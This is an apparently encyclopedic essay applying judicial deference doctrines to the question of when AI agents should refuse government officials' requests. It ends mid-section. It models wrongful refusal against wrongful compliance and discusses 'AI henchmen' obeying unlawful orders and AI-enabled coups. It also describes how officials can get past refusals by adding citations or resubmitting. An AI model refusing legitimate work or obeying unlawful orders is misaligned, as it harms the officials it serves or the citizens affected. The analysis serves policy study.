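# Judicial deference doctrines and how readily AI should refuse official requests

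## What deference is, and why the question arises for AI

Judicial deference is a court's practice of giving weight to another public body's judgment because that body made it, even where the judge might have decided differently. Courts defer to parliaments, ministries, regulators, juries and lower courts, in different degrees and for different reasons, and judges and scholars have argued since the late nineteenth century over explicit rules for how much. Those rules now bear on the design of artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to use AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks such as searching databases or writing and running code, as well as answer questions. Officials may give these agents improper instructions, so designers must decide how far an agent should trust an official. Courts face much the same problem when they review what officials have done.

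### Judicial review and its standards

Judicial review is a court proceeding in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. In England and Wales, the judge considers how the body reached its decision, not whether the decision was right, according to *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide for the public. A council that loses may therefore be able to make the same decision again, as long as it does so lawfully.

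In many countries courts can also test statutes against a constitution. Nearly three-quarters of the constitutions in force provide for some form of this review, as Ginsburg and Versteeg note in *Models of Constitutional Review*, and many of those countries are not democracies. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls review "strong" when courts may refuse to apply a statute and later courts must follow the refusal, so that the statute no longer has any practical effect. In weaker systems a court can declare that a statute endangers rights, and the legislature decides how to respond.

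A standard of review sets how convinced a reviewer must be before overturning a decision. American courts use a range of standards, which Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) sets out roughly as follows.

| Standard | Deference | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| De novo ("afresh") | None | Questions of law |
| Clearly erroneous | Minimal | Questions of fact |
| Reasonableness, or substantial evidence | Some | Jury decisions, formal agency decisions |
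| Arbitrary and capricious | More | Informal agency decisions |
| Abuse of discretion | More | Discretionary decisions |
| No review | Complete | Some agency actions, a decision not to prosecute |

Suppose an appeal judge thinks a trial judge probably misread a statute and probably also misjudged a witness. The misreading is enough to overturn the ruling, but the mistake about the witness is not, because an error of fact must be clear rather than just probable. The results differ despite equal doubt because American appeal courts sort decisions into law, fact and discretion before they ask how wrong a decision looks, as the Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, explains in its guide.

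In *Three Faces of Deference*, Horwitz writes that courts defer on two grounds, which often overlap. The first is legal authority, such as the power over the armed forces that the US Constitution gives to Congress rather than to judges. The second is knowledge, as when a fisheries agency understands herring stocks better than a judge does. Horwitz adds that the body receiving deference has obligations too, and should claim it only for decisions it reached by using its authority or expertise fully and fairly. A ministry that never assessed a threat, for example, should not ask others to defer to its judgment of that threat.

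### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

Another reason for judges to defer to elected bodies is that federal judges in the United States hold office for life, and voters cannot remove them. When these judges strike down a statute, they override representatives whom a majority chose. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel named this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). His wording, which The American Prospect (2005) quotes at length, also covers the acts of an elected executive. The book defended judicial review, as Friedman (2002) points out in *The Birth of an Academic Obsession*, though people remember it for the attack.

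Waldron opposes judicial review in countries with working democratic institutions where most citizens take rights seriously. He sees no reason to expect judges there to protect rights better than legislators do, and good reason to object when a handful of judges settle by majority vote what everyone else has argued about. In the 1960s, the British Parliament liberalised abortion law and abolished capital punishment after serious public debate. American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935.

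*The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon 2008) defends courts' power to strike down legislation while assuming, for the sake of argument, that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. A federal jury in a criminal case must be unanimous, and each juror must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, although a majority vote on the balance of probabilities would get more verdicts right. The legal system accepts the extra errors because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If infringing a right is likewise worse than overprotecting it, letting both courts and legislatures block laws may be better than giving only one of them that power. Fallon calls the case uneasy because it needs premises that the article does not try to prove, including that courts notice some dangers to rights that legislatures miss. The case is also weaker when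 both sides of a dispute have rights at stake.

Friedman doubts that the countermajoritarian difficulty is the timeless puzzle law professors think it is. People have accused American judges of thwarting the popular will since about 1800, but scholars began treating this as a standing theoretical problem only in the 1940s, and they rarely ask the same question about the Federal Reserve Board, whose members are also unelected. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Thayerism* that the right amount of deference depends on how well judges, legislators and others are likely to perform, so a rule of great deference may be sensible under one set of institutions and preposterous under another.

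Most of this debate is about statutes. Judicial review of what officials do is far less controversial, and even Waldron does not challenge it. Almost everyone accepts that officials, even elected ones, must act within their legal powers and that courts may hold them to those limits. Such review is also more common. Waldron cites research on the 1990s for the claim that most constitutional rulings of the US Supreme Court concern low-level bureaucrats, not legislatures. An official who types instructions to an AI agent is more like one of these bureaucrats than a legislature, so the democratic argument for deferring to that official is much weaker than the argument for deferring to a parliament.

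### Facts, law, policy and motive

A court can defer to an official on one question without deferring on others. The question may be what the facts are, what the law means, which policy to choose, or what the official's real reason for acting was.

All four came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the census. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 percent. The Secretary found the evidence inconclusive, partly because the earlier surveys behind the prediction had asked more than 45 other questions, any of which might have discouraged people from responding. The Court accepted that view of the facts as reasonable and left the policy choice to the Secretary, who thought fuller citizenship data was worth the risk of a lower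 response. The justices interpreted the law themselves, using the text of the Census Act to decide whether the Secretary's reports to Congress met its requirements.

Judges normally accept an official's stated reason, but the Court did not do so here. The Secretary said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the documents showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of that purpose. The Court concluded that the reason seemed contrived and upheld an order sending the decision back to the Secretary's department, but it did not hold that the question itself was unlawful.

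In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as requiring judges to review an agency's policy choices and factual findings deferentially but to decide questions of law for themselves.

The best-known doctrines differ a good deal in which of the four they cover. Two concern the meaning of law. Under the clear-mistake rule, a court strikes down a statute only when it is unconstitutional beyond reasonable question. Under Chevron deference, American courts from 1984 to 2024 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The European margin of appreciation mostly concerns policy, since it leaves national authorities some room in deciding how far to limit a right. Proportionality review, a step-by-step test of such limits, can narrow that room. Under the presumption of regularity,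 which covers conduct and motive, courts assume that officials have properly carried out their duties until someone shows otherwise.

### An official request to an AI agent

An interior ministry official might ask an AI agent to match phone-location data to the people who attended a banned demonstration, and cite an emergency decree as authority. This is an official request, meaning an instruction to an AI system from someone who acts, or claims to act, with public authority.

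How far the agent should defer depends largely on which of the official's judgments it would be trusting. Whether anyone at the demonstration committed violence is a question of fact, and the ministry probably knows the answer better than the agent does. Whether the decree covers the phone records of everyone who stood in a square is a question of law, and an agent that has the text may be about as well placed to read it as the official. Whether identifying the participants is worth the intrusion is a question of policy. The ministry's motive also matters, because it may be looking for arsonists or compiling a register of its opponents. The agent may have only one message to go on, whereas the judges in the census case had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents.

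An agent that declines this request blocks a person with public authority, who may be carrying out a policy that voters chose, and it does so on principles that a private company wrote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) raises this objection against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. It argues that a team in San Francisco settled the values of a model that operates in dozens of countries, and that no democratic body authorised the result. Bickel's difficulty is more severe here than it is for courts, because elected politicians appoint federal judges, and the people can amend a constitution if they dislike how judges have read it.

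An agent that always complies does a different kind of damage. Governments have had to rely on clerks, soldiers and police officers to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or stall when an order is plainly unlawful. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought believes probably prevented something worse. The law gives people further reason to refuse. An article in Lawfare cites Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders a special-forces team to assassinate a political rival. Whatever immunity the president might have, the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, and reason to fear prosecution if they did not. The threat of prosecution would not deter a program. *Law-Following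 AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI government agents without any built-in commitment to law, which might follow unlawful orders much more readily than human staff.

The concern that AI might remove the check provided by clerks and soldiers who refuse orders is a forecast, and it can easily overstate how often people refuse. Plenty of clerks and soldiers have done what they were told, so the check was always unreliable. But one clerk's choice, good or bad, settles one file, whereas a single model running in every department would tend to give the same answer in all of them.

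### Legality and legitimacy

If the decree does authorise the search, the search is legal, meaning that it conforms to the law in force. But it may not be legitimate, because legitimacy also depends on whether officials gain and use power by fair process, within the law, and subject to accountability.

A ruling party can pass a valid statute that adds seats to the constitutional court, then fill them with loyalists just before the court hears an election dispute. Every step is legal, and the government has freed itself from a check. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, calls the broader pattern an "executive coup" in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In such a coup, a sitting head of state erodes judicial independence and other restraints, usually without the abrupt break that marks a military coup.

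An official act can also be illegal but legitimate, though these cases tend to be smaller. For example, a mayor facing a flood might order an evacuation the day before the council can hold the vote that the law requires, openly admit to acting without it, and answer to the council and the courts afterwards. Breaking the law counts against the order, but most people would still call it a legitimate use of the office.

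Theorists disagree about where legitimacy comes from. Waldron argues that a system is legitimate if its design gives the losers of a vote good reason to obey, and that they have such a reason because they had an equal say. Fallon replies that people also have reason to respect decisions from institutions that protect rights well, whether or not they are democratic. The ministry's request could comply fully with the decree and still be illegitimate on either account, for instance if the government had issued the decree to postpone an election it expected to lose.

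### Withholding work is not striking down a decree

A court can void an official's act that it finds unlawful, but an AI agent that declines the ministry's request only withholds its own work. The decree stays in force, the location data stays where it was, and the official can turn to a human analyst or another company's model. A company's refusal has had a similar result. According to the University of Oxford, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the department signed a contract with OpenAI for substitute systems.

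A mistaken refusal may therefore only delay the official's policy, which makes it easier to defend than a mistaken judgment striking down a statute. For the same reason, a justified refusal achieves less, since it protects the demonstrators only until the official finds someone else to do the matching. An agent that defers is also more directly involved than a judge who defers, because it draws up the list of names itself, while the judge lets another person's act stand. But if the ministry no longer employed analysts who could do the work, and the few models on the market all declined the same requests, their refusals would stop the policy about as surely as a court order.

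## A refusal threshold as a trade-off between two errors

An AI agent that handles official requests can refuse a legitimate request (a wrongful refusal) or carry out an illegitimate one (a wrongful compliance). Suppose a ministry asks for phone data, saying it is looking for arsonists. Refusing is a mistake if that is true, and complying is a mistake if the government wants the data to compile a register of its opponents. A more suspicious agent complies wrongly less often but refuses wrongly more often. As long as the agent cannot be sure why the ministry wants the data, no setting eliminates both mistakes, so its designers have to choose a refusal threshold, which is the probability of illegitimacy above which the agent declines.

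### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is illegitimate, $C_R$ the cost of a wrongful refusal and $C_C$ the cost of a wrongful compliance. Correct decisions cost nothing. An agent that refuses is wrong with probability $1-p$, so refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_R$. Complying has an expected cost of $pC_C$. Refusal is the cheaper choice when $pC_C > (1-p)C_R$, which rearranges to

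$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_C}$$

The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed the same rule for trials in 1968. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds $1/(1 + D_g/D_i)$, where $D_g$ is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and $D_i$ is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same formula as the one for refusal, with conviction in place of refusal.

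If a wrongful compliance is 9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agent should refuse when the probability that compliance would be wrong exceeds 1/(1+9), or 10 percent. It should therefore turn down some requests that are probably fine. Conversely, anyone who wants an agent to be 95 percent certain before it refuses is implicitly treating a wrongful refusal as 19 times as bad as a wrongful compliance.

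| How the two errors compare | Refuse above |
|---|---|
| Wrongful compliance is 99 times as bad | 1% |
| Wrongful compliance is 9 times as bad | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Wrongful refusal is 3 times as bad | 75% |
| Wrongful refusal is 19 times as bad | 95% |

American civil courts mostly use the 50 percent standard, under which a plaintiff wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not. According to *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), some lawyers loosely attach 75 percent to the stricter "clear and convincing" standard. The clear-mistake rule, which requires a law to be unconstitutional beyond reasonable question, belongs near the bottom of the table.

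Kaplow argues that high stakes, the usual explanation for the strict criminal standard of proof, don't adequately explain it, because they make mistaken acquittals worse as well as mistaken convictions, and multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. The same reasoning applies when an official tells an AI agent that a request concerns national security. Refusing a genuine request may then be far more harmful, but so may helping with a bogus one. The agent has a reason to move its threshold only if the ratio between the two harms changes.

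Trials are an imperfect model for refusals. A court that punishes past conduct mainly affects how other people behave in anticipation, whereas an agent refuses to prevent something that has not happened yet. Kaplow therefore treats licences, zoning decisions and merger approvals as a separate category, and compares them to a doctor's choice of treatment. A driving examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence, even if both candidates are equally likely to be safe.

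In decisions like these, the harm from each error is the difference between the outcome if the decision-maker allows the act and the outcome if it refuses. Both harms are therefore small when the ministry can easily get its phone data matched elsewhere. If they shrink by the same proportion, the refusal threshold stays the same, but where it is set matters much less.

### Base rates

The agent still needs a value for $p$, and the suspicious features of a request are only part of what determines it. The other part is the base rate, meaning the share of requests of that kind that are illegitimate. Bayes' rule combines them:

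$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times L$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, and the likelihood ratio $L$ is how many times more likely the evidence is if the request is illegitimate than if it is legitimate.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is illegitimate. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of illegitimacy to only about 2 percent, while a ratio of 200 raises it to about 17 percent. An agent with a 10 percent threshold would comply in the first case and refuse in the second. It would refuse only if the ratio were at least 111.

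An agent might receive a million requests, 1,000 of them illegitimate, and use a test that catches 90 percent of the illegitimate ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly refuse 900 requests and wrongly refuse 9,990, so about 11 of every 12 refusals would be wrong. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful compliance as 9, the wrongful refusals add up to 9,990 units and the 100 illegitimate requests that slip through add 900, for a total of 10,890. Never refusing would cause only 9,000 units of harm, so acting on the test makes matters worse, even though the test is good by most standards. If a wrongful compliance were 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the same test would be well worth using.

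One in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate must vary widely. Nearly all requests to reformat tax letters are innocent, but requests to identify everyone at a demonstration are less likely to be, particularly under a government that has begun to prosecute its critics. If one such request in ten is illegitimate, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability that a given request is illegitimate to 69 percent. A designer can therefore sort requests into classes by features the agent can observe, and Kaplow notes that each class can have its own evidence threshold.

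Some people dislike judging an individual official by the record of a group. Kaplow acknowledges that using base rates in court is controversial, but thinks ignoring them would be harmful when the decision is about future conduct, just as no sensible doctor would read a test result without considering how common the disease is. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, a well-known attack on such methods, concludes that their usefulness for deciding cases and designing trial procedures has been greatly exaggerated, and that they conflict with other values the legal process serves. Part of that criticism applies here, since every number in these examples is a guess. The arithmetic is better suited to exposing inconsistent positions than to deciding a particular request. Someone who wants agents to catch nearly every abuse and almost never obstruct an honest official needs a much more accurate test,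 which no choice of threshold can provide.

### Costs that vary, and answers between yes and no

A single threshold for all requests would be a mistake even if everyone agreed on the base rates. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaplan thought the costs of error depended on the crime and even on the particular defendant, and gave this as one reason why judges do not tell jurors to convict above some fixed probability. For an AI agent, these costs depend largely on whether anyone can undo the result. If the agent wrongly declines to draft a press release, someone else can write it the next morning, but if it wrongly gives a ministry a list of demonstrators, nobody can undo the disclosure. This usually argues for a lower threshold where compliance is irreversible, but in an emergency the refusal may be the irreversible error, as when a mayor needs evacuation routes before a flood.

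The formula also assumes that the agent must either refuse or comply. Courts often face a choice like that, since a jury must find a defendant either guilty or not guilty. But an agent could also ask the ministry for a warrant, count the phones in the square without identifying their owners, match only the phones near a building that burned down, or pass the request to the department's lawyers. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a paper from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, likewise describes a range of responses for chatbots, from outright refusal to an answer with a disclaimer.

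Asking is often the best of these options. Suppose a question carries a loss of 0.1, a tenth of the loss from a wrongful refusal, and the answer settles whether the request is legitimate. If wrongful refusal and wrongful compliance still carry losses of 1 and 9, asking has a lower expected loss than complying when $p$ is above about 1 percent, and a lower expected loss than refusing when $p$ is below 90 percent. In the example with a million requests, the agent could ask about all 10,890 that its test flagged, for a loss of 1,089. The illegitimate requests that the test missed add 900, bringing the total to 1,989, less than a quarter of the loss from never refusing.

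This result depends heavily on the official giving an informative answer. If a dishonest official can type "yes, we have a warrant" and the agent has no way to check, asking takes time and the agent learns almost nothing. The agent would learn more if it could look up the warrant in a court's register.

### One model, many copies

Suppose an illegitimate scheme needs the cooperation of five offices, and the clerk in each office has an even chance of complying. If the clerks decide independently, all five comply about 3 percent of the time. If five copies of one model do the work and respond identically, all five comply half the time. The average number of wrongful compliances is 2.5 in both cases, so a calculation that weighs the expected harm of each request separately doesn't capture the difference.

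The danger of wrongly complying with a request depends partly on how many other offices use the same model. Identical wrongful refusals are also a problem. If a small town has an unusual but valid emergency law and every copy of the model misreads it, trying another department's agent won't help the town's officials.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem for banks and employers that screen applicants with a shared model. If one model wrongly rejects an applicant with probability $q$, then $t$ models trained on independent data all wrongly reject that applicant with probability $q^t$, which falls quickly as $t$ grows. Models trained on the same data may all make the error when the data contain nobody like that applicant. Rerunning the training can help if the error came from chance in the training process, but if it came from a gap in the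 data, the developer generally needs more data.

Buying models from several companies may not provide much independence either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the comparison, since two models may agree more than chance predicts simply because both get the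 easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. These tests give reason to expect correlated refusals, but none involved official requests, so they do not show how strong the correlation would be.

Vermeule (2003), in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It*, criticises legal theorists for recommending methods that would work well only if all judges adopted them, because judges disagree persistently and nobody can make them coordinate. Vermeule suggests, as a plausible guess rather than a finding, that this disagreement may be useful. Some judges are alert to politicians who tamper with the constitution and others to courts that block worthwhile reforms, so a mixed bench might make fewer errors in total than a uniform one. An AI developer, by contrast, can impose one method on every copy of a model, but doing so gives up any protection that a mix of methods offers.

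Deliberately mixing models obstructs a scheme that needs five offices to agree, but it helps an official who needs only one list of names and can take the request to the most compliant model. Mixing judges on one panel does not have this drawback.

### Officials who learn what passes

People change their behaviour once they know how a reviewer decides. Suppose 90 percent of legitimate requests cite a legal authority and only 30 percent of illegitimate ones do. A missing citation then has a likelihood ratio of 7, because 70 percent of illegitimate requests lack one against 10 percent of legitimate ones. Once dishonest officials notice that citations help, they will add them. When 90 percent of illegitimate requests cite an authority, the ratio falls to 1, so a missing citation carries no information and the agent catches fewer abuses at the same threshold.

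*Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the security company Irregular, describes a similar difficulty with requests for help with hacking. Attackers can hide their intentions or split a harmful job into several prompts that look harmless, so Irregular proposes basing refusals on a request's technical content rather than its stated purpose. This approach helps less with requests from officials, because matching phone records to a crowd is the same operation whether the ministry is looking for arsonists or political opponents. The two cases differ mostly in purpose and authority.

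An official can also get past a refusal by persisting. If the official submits ten versions of a request, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Persistence is much less effective against an agent that can see the earlier attempts than against one that treats every message as new.

A refusal threshold also affects which requests officials make. Kaplow points out that if courts demand stronger evidence, prosecutors who care about their success rate may bring fewer cases and prepare each one more thoroughly. Likewise, officials may stop sending improper requests if they expect the agent to refuse and record them. Suppose improper requests fall from 1,000 to 100 in a million. The test described earlier now produces 90 correct refusals and 9,999 wrongful ones. That record looks very poor, even though the test has deterred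 900 improper requests. Honest officials may also stop using the agent, a harm that a count of refusals would not show. In *Interpretation and Institutions*, Vermeule and Sunstein (2003) urge legal theorists to consider how a method would affect other institutions before recommending it to judges. The same advice applies to anyone who uses a fixed set of test prompts to choose a refusal threshold.

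### Presumption, certainty and the duty to give reasons

A deference doctrine can change the outcome of a review by setting the presumption the reviewer starts from, the certainty it needs, or who must produce reasons. In the earlier example, the request has a likelihood ratio of 20, the base rate is one in 1,000 and the refusal threshold is 10 percent, so the agent arrives at a probability of 2 percent and complies. If it starts from a base rate of one in 100, it arrives at 17 percent and refuses. It also refuses if it keeps the original base rate but lowers its threshold to 1 percent. If the official has to supply a warrant and does not, the agent can refuse without estimating a probability.

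The starting presumption is a claim about how officials behave, which audits and court records can support or undermine. The certainty required for a refusal depends on how bad each error is. If a government has excellent evidence that its officials are honest, that evidence justifies assuming a low base rate of improper requests, but using it to justify demanding 95 percent certainty before a refusal as well would count it twice.

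The duty to produce reasons is a separate matter. Kaplow notes that James Bradley Thayer, the law professor behind the clear-mistake rule, gave the classic account in 1890 of the difference between having to present evidence and having to persuade. An official who has a warrant can attach it in seconds, while an agent that has seen one message may have no way to discover that no warrant exists. Putting the duty on the official is therefore a small burden in ordinary cases, although it could be a large one in an emergency, when the paperwork may not exist yet.

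Courts are much more explicit about standards and burdens of proof for facts than for law. In *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology*, Lawson says that proving anything requires rules about what counts as evidence, how much weight it has and how much is enough. American law specifies how much is enough for every factual claim and gives one side the burden of proving it. With few exceptions, it does neither for claims about what a statute means. Lawson thinks this is a mistake and points out that courts have long assigned burdens of proof for foreign law without serious trouble. Ordinary legal practice therefore gives designers little to copy when they decide how sure an agent should be that a decree does not authorise a search.

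Vermeule's *Judging Under Uncertainty* (2006) bases a theory of legal interpretation on what judges are capable of. Goradia, in *From First-Best to Least-Worst* (2025), summarises the argument as follows. Judges cannot tell which methods of interpretation produce better results, lack the time to find out, and make mistakes with the materials they consult. They should therefore apply the plain text and, where it is ambiguous, accept the agency's reading. Siegel, in *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible*, doubts that abandoning the more ambitious methods would save as much as Vermeule supposes.

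Goradia tests the argument on an invented case in which an Australian education department moves the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils, most of them Indigenous, into smaller and poorer schools. A statute forbids refusing a child admission because of race. The department replies that it looked only at test scores, and under Vermeule's approach the court should accept that reading of the statute. Goradia shares Vermeule's low opinion of human judgment but extends it to officials, who have strong motives to avoid politically damaging limits on their own power.

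Limited time is a weak argument for deference by AI agents, because an agent can read a statute's entire legislative history much faster than a judge can. Ignorance is a stronger argument, because the agent may know nothing about the ministry beyond what the official has typed. That is a good reason to distrust the agent's estimate of $p$, and perhaps to prefer simple rules to case-by-case weighing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly asks the model to weigh considerations case by case, but it also lists some things the model should never do, which amounts to a threshold of zero for those requests. Deferring to the official would not solve the problem of ignorance, because the person who knows best whether a request is improper may also have the most reason to conceal it.

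## The clear-mistake rule

In 1893 the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer argued that a court should refuse to apply a statute only when the legislature has made a mistake about its powers so clear that it is "not open to rational question". Few doctrines of deference are this strong. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, read Thayer's article as an implicit reply to the conservative lawyers who were then pressing courts to block business regulation.

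### Thayer's argument

A constitution rarely settles every question about what a legislature may do. It may allow taxes for public purposes without making clear whether a subsidy to a private railway counts as a public purpose. Sensible people will read such words differently, and Thayer thought that the constitution leaves the legislature a range of readings, within which "whatever choice is rational is constitutional".

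Legislators also judge a statute's constitutionality before any court does, because they cannot pass it without deciding, at least implicitly, that they have the power to do so. Their decision is often final, because a court considers the question only if somebody with a private interest sues. Thayer inferred that the constitution entrusts this judgment to the legislature, and that judges owe the legislature's decision real respect on grounds of law and policy as well as courtesy.

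This changes the question a judge has to answer. A court interpreting a will decides for itself what the document means, but on Thayer's view a court reviewing a statute asks whether the legislature could reasonably have believed that the constitution allowed it. Thayer cited the judge and treatise writer Thomas Cooley, who imagined a legislator voting against a bill as unconstitutional, losing, and later becoming a judge. As a judge, he may have a duty to uphold the statute even though he still thinks it unconstitutional. Law & Liberty's *Judicial Review as Moral Hazard for Legislators and Citizens* compares the judge to a passenger who would have taken another road to the restaurant but accepts the driver's choice, as long as it isn't absurd.

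Thayer also compared judicial review to a judge's review of a civil jury verdict, which stands if reasonable jurors could have reached it. He knew that some legislators were reckless or incompetent. Sanders (2026) points out in *Reasonable Doubt About James Bradley Thayer* that Thayer wanted judges to assume legislators were careful and public-spirited anyway. Horwitz's condition that a body should claim deference only for decisions it reached fully and fairly has no place in this approach.

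Thayer was less clear about how much disagreement is enough to save a law. He quotes Cooley as saying that a court may block a tax only when its lack of a public purpose would be obvious to any mind at first glance. Elsewhere he says that the doubt must remain in the mind of a competent and properly instructed person. Sanders thinks Thayer leaned towards the "any mind" test. Taken literally, that test would prevent a court from striking down a statute whenever one of its judges dissented, because the dissent would show that the law's invalidity wasn't obvious to everyone.

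Thayer's last argument is that judicial review can make legislators and voters careless about the constitution. The lawyer and senator Daniel Webster had objected to the rule partly because legislators often vote for a bill assuming that judges will decide whether it is constitutional. Thayer saw the same habit as a reason for judges to hold back. If courts catch unconstitutional laws, legislators can stop worrying about passing them, and voters can stop worrying about electing people who do. Law & Liberty calls this moral hazard, the insurance term for carelessness encouraged by being insured. Thayer accepted that his approach left legislatures free to do a great deal of harm. He thought that courts could never do much to save a people from ruin, and that people would take more responsibility for their laws if they understood this.

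The argument is plausible, but Thayer's evidence for it was slight. He noted a common remark that legislatures in some countries without written constitutions respected private rights more than American ones did. Even Law & Liberty, which is sympathetic, concedes that the argument depends on many assumptions about behaviour. The opposite effect is also possible, since legislators who expect a court to examine a bill have a reason to draft it carefully.

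### Which legislatures the rule protects

Thayer wrote the rule for courts reviewing a legislature of equal rank, such as the US Supreme Court reviewing an act of Congress or a state court applying its own state's constitution. He allowed that his reasons might not apply when a federal court tests a state law against the US Constitution, because the federal court belongs to the superior government. He thought state courts should still use the rule when testing their own state's laws against the US Constitution. At the time, the losing side could take such a case to the Supreme Court only if the state court had upheld the law, so no higher court could correct a state court that wrongly struck one down.

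From the 1890s to 1937, the Supreme Court often struck down economic regulation, and most of these decisions fell under the exception for federal courts because they concerned state laws. Sanders cites a compilation of more than 200 decisions from those years against state laws. A later scholar had to add only seven on federal laws and one on a territorial law. Thayer's followers largely ignored the exception. The best known of them, Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Felix Frankfurter, urged deference to the states as well as to Congress.

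### Whether courts ever followed it

Thayer said he was restating an old rule, but his evidence was thin, mostly quotations from about a dozen state decisions and five Supreme Court decisions. Webb (2024), in *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint*, checked the claim against more than forty nineteenth-century treatises and reference works and hundreds of court decisions, and concluded that Thayer was right. By the 1890s, Webb argues, American lawyers widely accepted that judges should presume a statute constitutional, set it aside only for a clear violation, and require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If so, practice had settled the meaning of a judicial power that the Constitution left vague, and judges today have a legal reason to follow the rule.

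Webb concedes that courts did not always apply the reasonable-doubt standard they had accepted, and Sanders tried to measure how often they did. The study covers six states whose highest courts had endorsed the standard before 1880 and used it at least once between 1880 and 1884. In those five years the courts ruled on the constitutionality of a law 150 times. They mentioned the standard in 14 cases and upheld the law in all 14. In the other 136 cases they struck down 39 laws, or 29 percent.

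Sanders concludes that the standard was mostly rhetoric that judges used when they were upholding a law anyway. The 14 cases alone don't prove this, because judges who took the rule seriously would also have upheld more laws. Chance is a poor explanation for the pattern, because if courts struck down 26 percent of laws whether or not they mentioned the rule, 14 laws in a row would survive only about 1.5 percent of the time. The 39 laws are better evidence for Sanders's view, because courts that had endorsed a very demanding standard struck them down without claiming to have met it. However, four of the opinions did mention a test of clear error.

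Sanders works for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that wants courts to review legislation more actively, but the law professor Hugh Spitzer found much the same thing in recent cases. According to Sanders, Spitzer found 677 state rulings between 2000 and 2020 that used the standard, 83 percent of which upheld the law, and called the standard a "jingle" that courts add when convenient.

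Even the early judges who sincerely stated the rule may have meant something different from what Thayer thought. In *The Duty of Clarity*, McGinnis agrees that judges were supposed to strike down a statute only if it plainly contradicted the Constitution, but argues that they also had a duty to use every available legal method to determine the Constitution's meaning. Suppose a constitution forbids taxes on exports and the legislature taxes goods waiting at a dock. Thayer's judge would uphold the tax because reasonable people could disagree about whether the goods are exports. McGinnis's judge would study how lawyers used the word "exports" when the constitution was written, and would strike down the tax if that usage clearly covered the goods.

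In Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint*, McGinnis summarises this argument and traces the difference to the English legal philosopher John Austin. Austin thought that judges inevitably make law where a text is vague. Thayer agreed, and preferred to let the legislature make it. The founders' generation thought that there was usually a meaning to discover. Christopher Green, whose survey of early state decisions Sanders describes, comes close to McGinnis's view. Green thinks a judge must answer every serious argument in a law's favour, but need not defer to one that turns out to be wrong.

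In *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, Moyn and Stern (2023) use Thayer's notes and letters to work out why he wanted the clear-mistake rule. In late summer 1883 he came home from England, where he had watched the debate over a bill that would nearly double the electorate. That October the Supreme Court decided the Civil Rights Cases, striking down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which had banned racial discrimination in places such as inns and theatres. Thayer wanted Congress to have something like the authority of the British Parliament, because he believed that a mass electorate would learn from its mistakes better than any ruling elite. He borrowed the idea of reasonable doubt from the law of evidence, his other subject, and asked judges to apply it to their own decisions. Moyn and Stern admire his aim but think the rule was a serious mistake, because it left judges to limit their own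 power.

### Buck and Gobitis

In *Originalism and James Bradley Thayer*, Calabresi (2019) partly blames Thayer's approach for some of the worst decisions in American law. They include *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation on trains, and *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes.

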